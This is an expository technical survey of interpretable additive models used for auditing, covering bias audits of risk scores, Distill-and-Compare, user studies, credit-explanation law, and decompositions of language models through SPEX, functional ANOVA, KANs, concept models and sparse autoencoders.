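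Additive models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about the effect of race, as a comparison on the Broward County records of reoffending shows. An ordinary explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adjusts the curve for each input in turn, had an AUC of 0.743 and showed a clear effect for race. A spline model with the same AUC showed a strong one. A variant of the EBM that always extends whichever curve reduces the error most, and so relies on fewer inputs, had an AUC of 0.745 and showed little or no effect. Someone who picked the most accurate of the three would have concluded that race made almost no difference.

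Race still influences the variant's predictions. Because of concurvity, the variant can pick up much of the same information from other inputs, where a reader will not recognize it. For detecting bias, Chang and colleagues therefore recommend algorithms that spread credit over many inputs.

They also found that relying on fewer inputs can hurt small groups. On census income data, the variant's prediction error (measured by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes) was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". In the Broward County data, the error was 0.5% higher overall and 6% higher for the 31 Asian defendants, but 2% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Because the groups are so small, these figures are weak evidence about any one of them.

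The choice of algorithm can also hide errors in the data. In intensive care records, hospitals often had not measured how well healthier patients' lungs were passing oxygen into the blood. Whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM's curve shows a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which reveals the substitution. The spline can't bend sharply enough to fit this drop, so its curve is distorted from 300 to 600 and understates the risk of patients whose true values lie in that range.

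Tree-based models also showed dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve with no jumps, tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. A sudden step in an EBM is therefore a reason to investigate, and an auditor can fit a different kind of additive model to see whether the step appears there too.

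### Auditing a closed model through a copy

Often the auditor can neither read the model nor query it, and has only a set of past cases with their scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this situation, which also requires each case's outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid.

The auditor trains two additive models on the same cases and inputs. The first imitates the closed model by predicting its scores, and the second predicts the actual outcomes. If the scores do not rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome, the auditor first transforms them so that they do, which puts both models in the same units. Subtracting one model's curve from the other's then shows where the closed model assigns more or less risk than the outcomes warrant. Tan and colleagues refit both models on many subsets of the data to estimate how much of each difference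 could be due to chance.

"Distill-and-Compare" first tests its method, which trains an additive model to copy a risk score, on two scores whose contents were partly known. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police is carrying a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object and one point each for two other signs. From 126,457 scored stops with 40 inputs, the copy recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other input zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 inputs and said that the score used eight of them. The copy had nearly flat curves for the other eight, including race and sex, which supports the police's statement. A second additive model, trained on actual outcomes, did use those eight, so they carried information that the police score had left out.

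The audit of COMPAS gave a less certain result. The two models agreed on the effect of prior offenses. The copy assigned more risk to African Americans and less to white defendants than the outcomes warranted. It also assigned low risk to people aged 18 and 19, although the outcomes suggested they were at the highest risk.

But the additive model copied COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly, always guessing the middle would give an error of 2.9, so the model would explain only about half of the variation. A random forest did no better, which suggests that the additive form was not the cause of the error. Adding 3,000 cases reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues concluded that the records probably lacked inputs that COMPAS uses.

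"Distill-and-Compare" tests whether a risk score uses information missing from the available records by comparing the errors of two models, one trained to copy the score and the other to predict the outcome. Suppose COMPAS uses an answer that is missing from the records and helps to predict reoffending. For people with an unusual answer, the first model will tend to misjudge the score and the second will tend to misjudge the outcome, so their errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores in the study, which supports the view that COMPAS uses information missing from the records.

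The race curve in the additive copy of COMPAS shows that defendants of different races with the same recorded history received different scores on average, but it doesn't show why. COMPAS might use race, or it might use unrecorded answers that differ between the groups, which is the objection Rudin raised against ProPublica's analysis. Tan and colleagues include race in the copy to detect unequal scores even when the closed model has no race input.

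Their test can detect a missing input only if that input predicts the outcome. If a builder gave weight to something irrelevant to reoffending, the outcome model would predict just as well without it, and the errors would not be correlated. An auditor looking for unfair treatment would particularly want to find such an input. The comparison with outcomes can also mislead because, as Tan and colleagues point out, past discrimination may have distorted the outcomes.

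The fourth audit examined the grades that Lending Club, an online lender, gave to loans between 2007 and 2011. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than later. In the copy of Lending Club's score, the effect of a mortgage changed much less. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its model slowly. They found this pattern without asking about mortgages beforehand, which they see as the advantage of reading a whole model over testing one suspected input at a time.

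### What readers do with a transparent model

All these audits depended on specialists who knew what to look for. Experiments with other readers have had mixed results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, and the model had either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation could make a difference.

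In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a two-input model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions, which is good evidence that they understood it. However, they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, although participants would on average have done better if they had simply followed the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights made estimates closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and ordinary US prices gave the same result.

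The remaining experiments suggest that the weights drew attention away from the apartment. When people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the transparent version corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out the odd combination of rooms, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. An audit procedure could similarly have reviewers judge each case before seeing the model, and could flag unusual cases. However, the experiments tested lists of weights, and curves may be easier or harder to read.

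Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build models for a living. They planted faults in census data on incomes and gave 11 data scientists a trained model with tools for inspecting it. Six had an EBM and its graphs. Five had a black box and SHAP, a program that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The questions steered participants toward each fault, and Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing it:

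| Planted problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for a tenth of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education entered as two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to guide improvements | 8 of 11 |

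The first fault is the same kind of substitution that showed up at 332 in the intensive-care data. It produced a spike at age 38, and one EBM user took this as evidence that being 38 raises a person's income. On average, participants rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the tools' real output, and the others saw a version with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This second group had less confidence in the model but was no less willing to deploy it. EBM users read the graphs more accurately than SHAP users and found them less tiring. But only 2% of all participants correctly explained what the vertical axis of a single input's graph meant, and nearly half did not understand it at all. More experienced participants read the graphs better and were more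 reluctant to deploy the model.

In a more recent test, people who read plots of the bike-rental model also made many mistakes, so unfamiliar software was probably not the only cause of these problems. None of these studies tested professional auditors who had time to investigate and a specific property to check.

A standard measure would make such experiments easier to compare. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, propose dividing the information that a person's answers share with the model's predictions by the time the person takes, then measuring how much this rate improves when people see an explanation. To detect excessive trust, they divide the same rate by the corresponding rate for the correct answers. A ratio above 1 means that the person follows the model more closely than the truth. Their model classified film reviews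 as positive or negative and was right 87% of the time. Someone who copied every prediction would get the top score on a measure of understanding alone, but would share 1 bit per review with the model and only about 0.44 bits with the truth, a ratio of 2.3.

### Questions that are hard even for additive models

Some questions about an additive model are too difficult to answer by looking at its graphs, and a computer may need an impractical amount of time as well. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, worked out which ones. A small invented case shows what the questions mean. A lender approves applicants whose points add up to 0 or more, and one applicant has −15:

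| Input | Applicant's points | Highest possible points |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −14 | +10 |
| Years in work | −3 | +8 |
| Savings | +2 | +12 |

Changing one input could reverse the decision, because improving the debt ratio could add 24 points. Guaranteeing the refusal, whatever the other inputs are, takes at least two facts. The debt ratio alone is not enough, since the best possible values for the other two inputs would bring the total to +6. The debt ratio and years in work together are enough, because even the best savings would leave the total at −5. The debt ratio and savings together also guarantee the refusal. There are therefore two equally short reasons for the refusal, even though the model and its points are completely fixed.

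A computer can answer both questions quickly by finding the highest and lowest points of each curve and starting with the inputs that can change the total most. Other questions concern all possible applicants at once. In the table below, "hard" means that no algorithm can answer every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true. The results assume that each input has a short list of possible values.

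| Question | Additive model | Neural network or tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse this decision? | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees this decision? | Fast | Hard |
| Can this input ever change a decision? | Hard | Hard |
| If some inputs stay fixed, what share of the remaining combinations gives the same decision? | Hard | Hard |
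| What is an input's Shapley value for the score? | Fast | Hard |
| What is an input's Shapley value for the decision? | Hard | Hard |

An additive model's curve for age shows whether age enters the score, but it may not show whether age can ever change a decision. If the curve is flat, age never matters. But suppose the model scores in whole points, age adds either 0 or 1, and approval takes 100. Age can then change a decision only if some combination of the other inputs adds up to exactly 99, and checking whether some numbers in a list add up to an exact total is a classic hard computational problem.

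SHAP estimates an input's Shapley value, which is the average change the input makes to the output across every order in which the inputs could be added. In an additive score with independent inputs, the order makes no difference, so the Shapley value is the height of that input's centered curve. This no longer holds when the score is turned into a yes-or-no decision, because the same 5 points may decide one case and make no difference in another.

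Bassan and colleagues show that rounding can make counting questions manageable. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have about a billion combinations, but if each input's contribution is rounded to a whole number of points from 0 to 10, there are at most 301 possible totals. A computer can go through the inputs one at a time, counting how many combinations lead to each total.

They also prove that even questions that are otherwise fast to answer become hard for neural additive models when inputs are continuous, because finding the maximum of a curve defined by a neural network is hard. They prove the same for EBMs, but software usually stores an EBM's curves as finite lists of steps, which a computer can search directly. These are worst-case results, so a particular model may be easy to analyze. The results also cover only curves, leaving open how pair terms affect the difficulty.

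### Giving an applicant reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an applicant to be able to give the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, even when their connection with repayment is not obvious to the applicant.

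An additive score supplies a contribution for every factor, but the lender still has to decide what to compare it with. The regulation's official commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. Another uses the average for applicants who only just passed. Take the refused applicant again, and suppose that the curves average zero over all applicants, while those who just passed averaged −6 for debt ratio, −1 for years in work and +7 for savings:

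| Input | Below the average of all applicants | Below the average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 14 points | 8 points |
| Years in work | 3 points | 2 points |
| Savings | None (2 points above) | 5 points |

The debt ratio is the first reason under both methods, but the second is years in work under one and savings under the other. Both lists are accurate and acceptable, so an auditor who compares lenders' notices needs to know which method each lender used.

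Two of the data scientists Wang and colleagues interviewed said they also had to remove counterintuitive patterns from their models because of the duty to explain. One described applicants calling to demand an explanation on the spot. Editing the curve keeps the explanation truthful because the lender then uses the edited model, whereas giving a more plausible reason without changing the model would be untruthful.

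The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit assessment, that handing over a complex formula is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. For an additive score, a lender can work this out by reading each feature's curve at different values.

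The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If a decision based on such a system seriously affects someone, that person is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. An additive score can provide the main elements of a decision. To explain the system's role, the lender must also say what its staff did with the score, such as whether anyone reviewed the case or could have overruled the result.

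## Additive and Kolmogorov–Arnold decompositions inside language models

A lender can use an additive credit score to explain why it refused credit, because each input is a column with a fixed meaning. A prompt has no such columns, so anyone who wants to decompose a language model must first choose what to count as an input. Researchers have tried the presence or absence of each word, a few deliberately varied words, the activations in a layer, and a list of named concepts.

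### Interactions among the parts of a prompt

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's behavior on a single prompt as a function of yes-or-no inputs, one for each word, which record whether the word is present or masked. For example, if a model rates the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", the method replaces some of the words with a mask token, runs the model again and records one number. This number is the score for "positive" if the model is a classifier, or a measure of how likely the model still is to give its original answer if it writes text.

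If all combinations of masks count equally, the inputs are independent and the function has a unique functional ANOVA. Each term takes only two values, some number and its negative, depending on whether an even or odd number of the words in its group are present. With invented scores for two of the words, which average zero, the terms are:

| Words present | Score | Term for "never" | Term for "fails" | Pair term |
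|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Only "never" | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only "fails" | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

On average, "fails" has no effect, because it raises the score by 2 when "never" is present and lowers it by 2 when "never" is missing. A method that credits each word separately would miss this interaction.

A prompt of 100 words has about 10³⁰ possible maskings and 75 million groups of five words. SPEX can search the prompt only by assuming that few groups have large terms. It masks the words in regular patterns, which make the terms add up into 256 measurable totals. Because few terms are large, most totals contain at most one large term.

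To learn which words that term involves, SPEX reverses the masking of selected words, hiding the visible ones and restoring the hidden ones. Reversing a single word flips the sign of only the terms whose group contains it. Reversing words one at a time would take 100 rounds. SPEX instead reverses sets of words chosen according to an error-correcting code, so about 40 rounds identify the group even if noise corrupts some of the signs. It then subtracts the terms it has found and re-examines the totals. With three masking patterns, explaining the model's response to one prompt takes 31,488 runs of the model.

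Kang and colleagues measure exactness by predicting the model's output for 10,000 random masks and computing R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. The table compares SPEX with the better of two methods that add up single-part effects:

| Task and length of prompt | SPEX | Single-part effects |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
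| Questions on a paragraph, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions help, but for long prompts they leave much of the model's behavior unexplained. R² also gives little weight to behavior that depends on many words at once, because it is measured on texts with about half the words hidden at random. For example, a model might misbehave only when ten particular words are all present. Only about one random mask in a thousand leaves all ten in place, so an explanation could miss this behavior completely with almost no loss in R².

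Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They changed the trolley puzzle so that the trolley was rolling away from the five people, then asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP, which scores words individually, gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction is consistent with this explanation, but a more direct test would be to rewrite the puzzle without those words and see whether the mistake disappears.

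*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using the finding that when a group of words had one of the largest terms, the groups made by leaving out one word usually did too. This pattern resembles the staircase functions that networks learn more easily than parity. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the outputs for random masks, converts the trees exactly into ANOVA terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms predicted the model's output as well as the full set. The method does worse when large terms are not accompanied by these smaller ones. In a simulation with ten interactions of five inputs each and no smaller terms, the boosted trees performed poorly, just as methods that build up from small terms fail on parity.

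The same procedure works on anything a researcher can switch off, including attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Butler and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, three layers (96 heads) at a time. They switched off 5,000 random subsets of these heads and recorded how many of 120 history questions the model still answered correctly. They then used the fitted terms to decide which heads to remove. The pruned models did better on new questions than models pruned using single-head effects alone. Although the heads' outputs are all added to the residual stream, their effects on accuracy are not additive. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the effects in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

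### Functional ANOVA on a model's activations

The terms that SPEX recovers describe which words affect an output together, but not how the model combines them. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, applied functional ANOVA to the vectors inside language models. Their prompts mention, for example, a conference between January 13 and March 13, say that this is the same time as between May 13 and some other date, and stop just before the month. The right answer is July. If A, B and C are the three given months, numbered from 0 to 11, the answer is

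D = C + (B − A)

counting around the year. The prompt never states the gap B − A, so the model has to infer it.

Each of the three months can take 12 values, which makes 1,728 prompts. Arora and colleagues ran all of them in ten versions with different names, dates and words for the event. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month first in 62% of cases and among its top three in 85%. After each of the model's 32 layers, they recorded the vector φ at the last token and split it into

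φ(A, B, C) = μ + hA + hB + hC + hAB + hBC + hCA + hABC

where μ is the mean and every term is itself a vector. The term hAB, for instance, is the joint effect of the first two months. The terms are unique because the prompts include every combination of months equally often, which ordinary text would not.

The pair term hAB could take a different value for each of the 144 pairs of months. In the middle layers it depended mostly on the gap B − A, so January–March and June–August gave similar vectors. The three-month term hABC had no such pattern at first. Around layers 17 and 18 it began to depend on the answer D and grew sharply, while the pair term shrank.

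To test whether the model uses these terms, Arora and colleagues subtracted one of them at one layer and let the model continue. Removing hAB did the most damage around layers 15 to 17, and removing hABC sharply lowered accuracy from about layer 18. They also tried discarding everything except the mean and one term. Keeping hAB preserved accuracy until about layer 17. Keeping hABC did not help before then, but afterwards it made the model more accurate than it was without any intervention. Arora and colleagues suggest that some of the discarded terms interfere with the answer in the last layers. Keeping only the mean and hABC is not a practical way to improve the model, because calculating hABC for one prompt requires running the model on the whole set of prompts.

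Other interventions support the same account. Removing hAB at layer 15 prevented hABC from growing at layer 18, so the later term depends on the earlier one. Replacing the average vector for one gap with the average vector for a gap four months longer tended to move the answer four months later. Removing the pair term for months lowered the model's accuracy, and substituting the pair term from similar prompts about hours of the clock restored much of what was lost.

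In the middle layers, the other two pair terms, hBC and hCA, also depended strongly on the gaps between their months, yet removing either one hardly changed accuracy. Someone who only plotted the vectors might have concluded that the model solves the problem by computing C − B. The same pattern appeared faintly in a control where the prompt only listed three months and asked for the second, so it can arise just because months occur together, even when the task requires no arithmetic. In that control, hABC stayed close to zero.

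These interventions changed only the last token's vector. Later layers can recompute information from earlier tokens, so a term that has no effect at one position may still matter at another. In seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and for weekdays and musical notes as well as months, the pair term always mattered earlier than the three-month term, though the shift was more gradual in Google's Gemma models.

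Extending the method to ordinary prompts would be much harder. A fourth month would increase the set to 20,736 prompts, and a sixth to about 3 million. The researcher also has to know in advance which words to vary and, to recognize the order in a term, which quantity the model might be computing. An auditor can therefore use the method to test a specific hypothesis about a model, but it is much less suited to searching for faults that nobody has thought of.

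### Every curve in a small KAN language model

With a KAN, the decomposition is part of the model, so it does not depend on a set of prompts. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on 60,000 short exchanges with a fictional fish. Its feed-forward layers were KAN layers instead of MLPs. Each KAN layer maps 384 inputs to 384 outputs with a learned curve on every connection, for a total of 147,456 curves per layer and 884,736 in the model.

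Alves and Vicente reconstructed every curve. Only 0.4% were essentially inactive, and 87.8% differed from the best straight line by more than a tenth of their own size. Four basic shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation among the curves in each layer, both in the trained network and in an untrained one. Four shapes were bound to capture nearly all the variation because each curve had only two spline intervals and was therefore a weighted sum of six fixed functions.

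They then took the 50 most active curves in each layer and tried to fit each with a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic or one of three standard S-shaped or bent curves. They counted a fit as good if it explained more than 99% of the curve's variation. In the main audit 93.3% of the curves passed, compared with about 63% in an untrained network, so training did make the most active curves simpler. To see how far this depended on the coarse splines, they trained further networks with more intervals:

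| Intervals per curve | Validation loss | Variation explained by four shapes | Active curves with a good simple fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

The last network never trained properly. Alves and Vicente call the first three losses comparable and conclude that the simple formulas come from the coarse splines rather than from KANs in general. "Comparable" understates the difference, since the loss rises by 0.083 from two intervals to ten, about seven times the gap between the two-interval KAN and an ordinary MLP. The finer splines made the curves harder to describe and did not improve the predictions. The 18.7% at five intervals is consistent with Bagrow and Bongard's finding that most active curves in standard KANs have no close match among named functions.

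Even the 97% is weaker evidence of simplicity than it looks, because the most common formula was a cubic, which has four adjustable numbers, and each curve in the two-interval network has only six. Alves and Vicente describe the fits as approximations over the observed range, not as laws the network has discovered. The results were nearly identical when they repeated the audit on five networks trained on BabyLM, a standard collection of about 10 million words of simple text. In those networks, 92.8% of the most active curves had a good simple fit, against 64.3% without training.

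The curves can also guide pruning. Alves and Vicente ranked them by activity and set the least active to zero, then did something similar with the hidden units of an MLP. The table shows how much the validation loss rose:

| Share removed | KAN, least active curves | KAN, random curves | MLP, least active units | MLP, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
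| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

The ranking clearly identifies curves that the KAN can do without, and it is computed from the curves alone, without running the model on any text. But the MLP also loses little accuracy when pruned, and removing up to 30% of its units has about the same effect whether they are the least active or chosen at random. A network's accuracy after pruning is therefore poor evidence that anyone understands what is left.

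### What a curve on an internal number leaves out

A curve in an additive credit model has age or income on its horizontal axis. A curve in the KAN language model might instead plot the contribution of the 17th number in one vector to the 203rd number in the next. The curve describes that step exactly, but neither number corresponds to a named quantity like age or income.

Feature superposition makes the problem worse. In the example from Shi and colleagues, one number stores two rare features as the first minus the second. Suppose the first is French text, the second is computer code, and a KAN curve squares the number. Its output is 1 for French, 1 for code, and 0 for neither. The formula x² is short and exact, but someone who has only the curve cannot tell that it detects "French or code". They would have to look at the texts where the number is far from zero, as they would with a unit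 in an MLP.

A single curve is also a small part of the computation, because each output number is the sum of 384 curves and the attention layers between the KAN layers still use ordinary weights. Looking at every curve in the model for one second each would take ten days without a break, even though the model has under 10 million parameters. Alves and Vicente say that any claim about which curves cause a behavior would need to be tested with separate interventions.

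### Do KAN layers make good language models?

Alves and Vicente also tested whether KAN layers could replace MLPs without a loss of quality. They trained four main designs on BabyLM from ten random starts each, with about 13.8 million parameters per model. One was SwiGLU, the gated kind of MLP that most large language models use. The grammar tests ask which of two sentences a model finds more probable, so guessing scores 50%:

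| Feed-forward layer | Validation loss | Main grammar test | Supplementary grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| Polynomial KAN | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| Rational-function KAN | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The differences in loss are reliable but don't carry over to the tests. The rational-function KAN scored 0.7 points higher than the ordinary MLP on the main test but lower on the supplementary one. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, every model scored at chance.

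The two KANs in this table keep the MLP's large weight matrices and replace only its fixed activation function, using a few learned curves shared by groups of units. Unlike the KANs that Alves and Vicente audited, they have no separate curve for each connection. The spline KAN, which does, scored about 59% on a shorter version of the main grammar test, some 4 points below the others. On the fish data it also had a slightly higher loss than the MLP and took twice as long to generate text, though it had 15% fewer parameters. At this scale, the KAN layers that performed about as well as MLPs lacked the per-connection curves, which are most of what makes a KAN readable.

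Larger models did no better. With about 125 million parameters, a network with a tiny MLP on every connection reached a perplexity of 20.96 on Wikipedia text, against 16.58 for an ordinary transformer. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. With 286 million parameters, the better of two rational-function KANs needed 0.890 bits to encode each byte of text, against 0.846 for SwiGLU, and processed text at little more than half the speed. The KAN improved to 0.862 with gentler settings and twice the training steps, but Alves and Vicente did not give the MLP the same extra training. Each result comes from a single run, so these results cannot rule out that some KAN design would catch up with more training or better software.

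### Adding up named concepts

Internal numbers lack names because ordinary training gives them none. A different approach is to train the model on named concepts from the start. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model of this kind, which the company trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), explains that the model splits its hidden vector into a part k from known concepts, a part u from unknown concepts and a residual ε. The last layer is linear, so the score for any possible next token is

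w·k + w·u + w·ε

where w is the list of weights for that token. The known part is a sum as well. According to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which used the model in an experiment, there are 33,732 known concepts. Each has its own vector, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1 before adding it to the total.

The sum is exact, as is any split of a vector that counts the remainder as a part. Its usefulness for auditing depends on how much of the score comes from parts that a person can name. If a token's score is 6, with 2 from known concepts, 3 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual, an auditor who reads every named contribution has accounted for a third of the score. People can sometimes name the unknown concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of them, including one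 for British spelling and one for broken text encoding.

The hidden vector does not determine the activations that produced it either. It has 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the number of known concepts, so many different sets of activations would add up to the same vector and give the same predictions. The model always computes one particular set, but only its training ties that set to the concepts' names. The activations also come from a full transformer, which can combine all the words of the prompt in any way, so the model is additive in its concepts but not in its inputs. An auditor can see how much a concept called "medical advice" added to a token's score, but not why the model activated that concept.

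Changing the concepts in Steerling changes what the model writes. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compared several concept-based models by suppressing or injecting groups of related concepts and measuring the probability of words associated with them. In Steerling, suppressing a group brought that probability close to zero, and injecting it raised the probability to about the same level as in a standard concept-based model. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers injected concepts into Steerling's early layers but changed only the activations in the other models. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes auditing models by finding the concepts behind a harmful output and suppressing them, but its evidence is the company's own demonstration.

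*The Standard Interpretable Model* also points out that Steerling relies only on its training objective to keep concepts separate and consistent, and that its architecture does not guarantee this. An auditor can calculate a concept's contribution to a score, but the concept's name is a prediction about which texts will activate it, and the auditor would have to check that prediction on texts the model was not trained on.

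## How mechanistic interpretability takes large networks apart

Most language models have no named concepts built in, so anyone who wants to interpret one has to work with what it learned in training. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers split a trained network into parts, name them and work out how they combine. According to Barez and colleagues, early researchers inspected neurons by hand, and by mid-2024 automatic methods could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

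### Why the residual stream is hard to read

A transformer's residual stream is already an exact sum, but each layer computes its term from what the earlier layers have added. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. An attention layer adds 2, and an MLP then adds the amount by which the total exceeds 2, which is 1, bringing the total to 4. If a researcher removes the attention layer, the MLP adds nothing and the total is only 1. Removing a term of 2 has lowered the total by 3, which cannot happen in an additive model.

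Feature superposition adds a second difficulty. Take the tiny network that stored five features in two dimensions, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The network can check for a feature by measuring how far the stored vector extends along that feature's arrow. If each arrow has length 1 and the features are numbered around the pentagon, the readings are:

| Features present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
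|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A threshold of 0.5 identifies the features correctly when only feature 1 is present, or features 1 and 2. When features 1 and 3 are present, the network misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. If feature 1 points along the horizontal axis, the top row of the table also gives each feature's horizontal coordinate, so that coordinate responds to all five features.

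### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover the separate arrows. It rewrites a vector x from one place in the model as

x = b + a1·d1 + a2·d2 + … + am·dm + e

The SAE learns the directions d, which form a dictionary that usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Only a few of the activations a are nonzero on any given token. The constant b is the same for every token, and e is the error, the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct. An encoder computes the activations from x with one layer of weights, followed by a ReLU or by a rule that keeps only the k largest (TopK). Training makes e small while keeping few activations above zero. Researchers then name each direction by reading the passages on which it is active.

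Without the preference for few activations, the choice of which features to use to describe a vector would be arbitrary. In the pentagon, the vector for feature 1 equals 1.62 times the vector for feature 2 plus 1.62 times the vector for feature 5. An SAE favors the description with one active feature. This relies on the assumption that the network's own features are rarely active together, much as SPEX relies on the assumption that a prompt has few large interactions.

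Like Steerling's residual, e makes the sum exact whatever the other parts are, so a better test is to discard e and let the model continue from the reconstructed vector. OpenAI researchers did this at one layer of GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million features. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute. Losing a small part of one vector therefore made GPT-4's predictions noticeably worse, although the comparison makes the loss look larger than it is because most of a model's improvement comes early in training.

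### Training the same autoencoder twice

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once using the directions the encoders respond to and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

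By this standard, two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, had 42% of their features in common, with about 33,000 features in each. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted well where the feature would be active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who searched only the second SAE for the legal concept could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent it.

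Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with ReLUs and a penalty on total activation shared more features than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the ReLU design with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a list of the model's true features.

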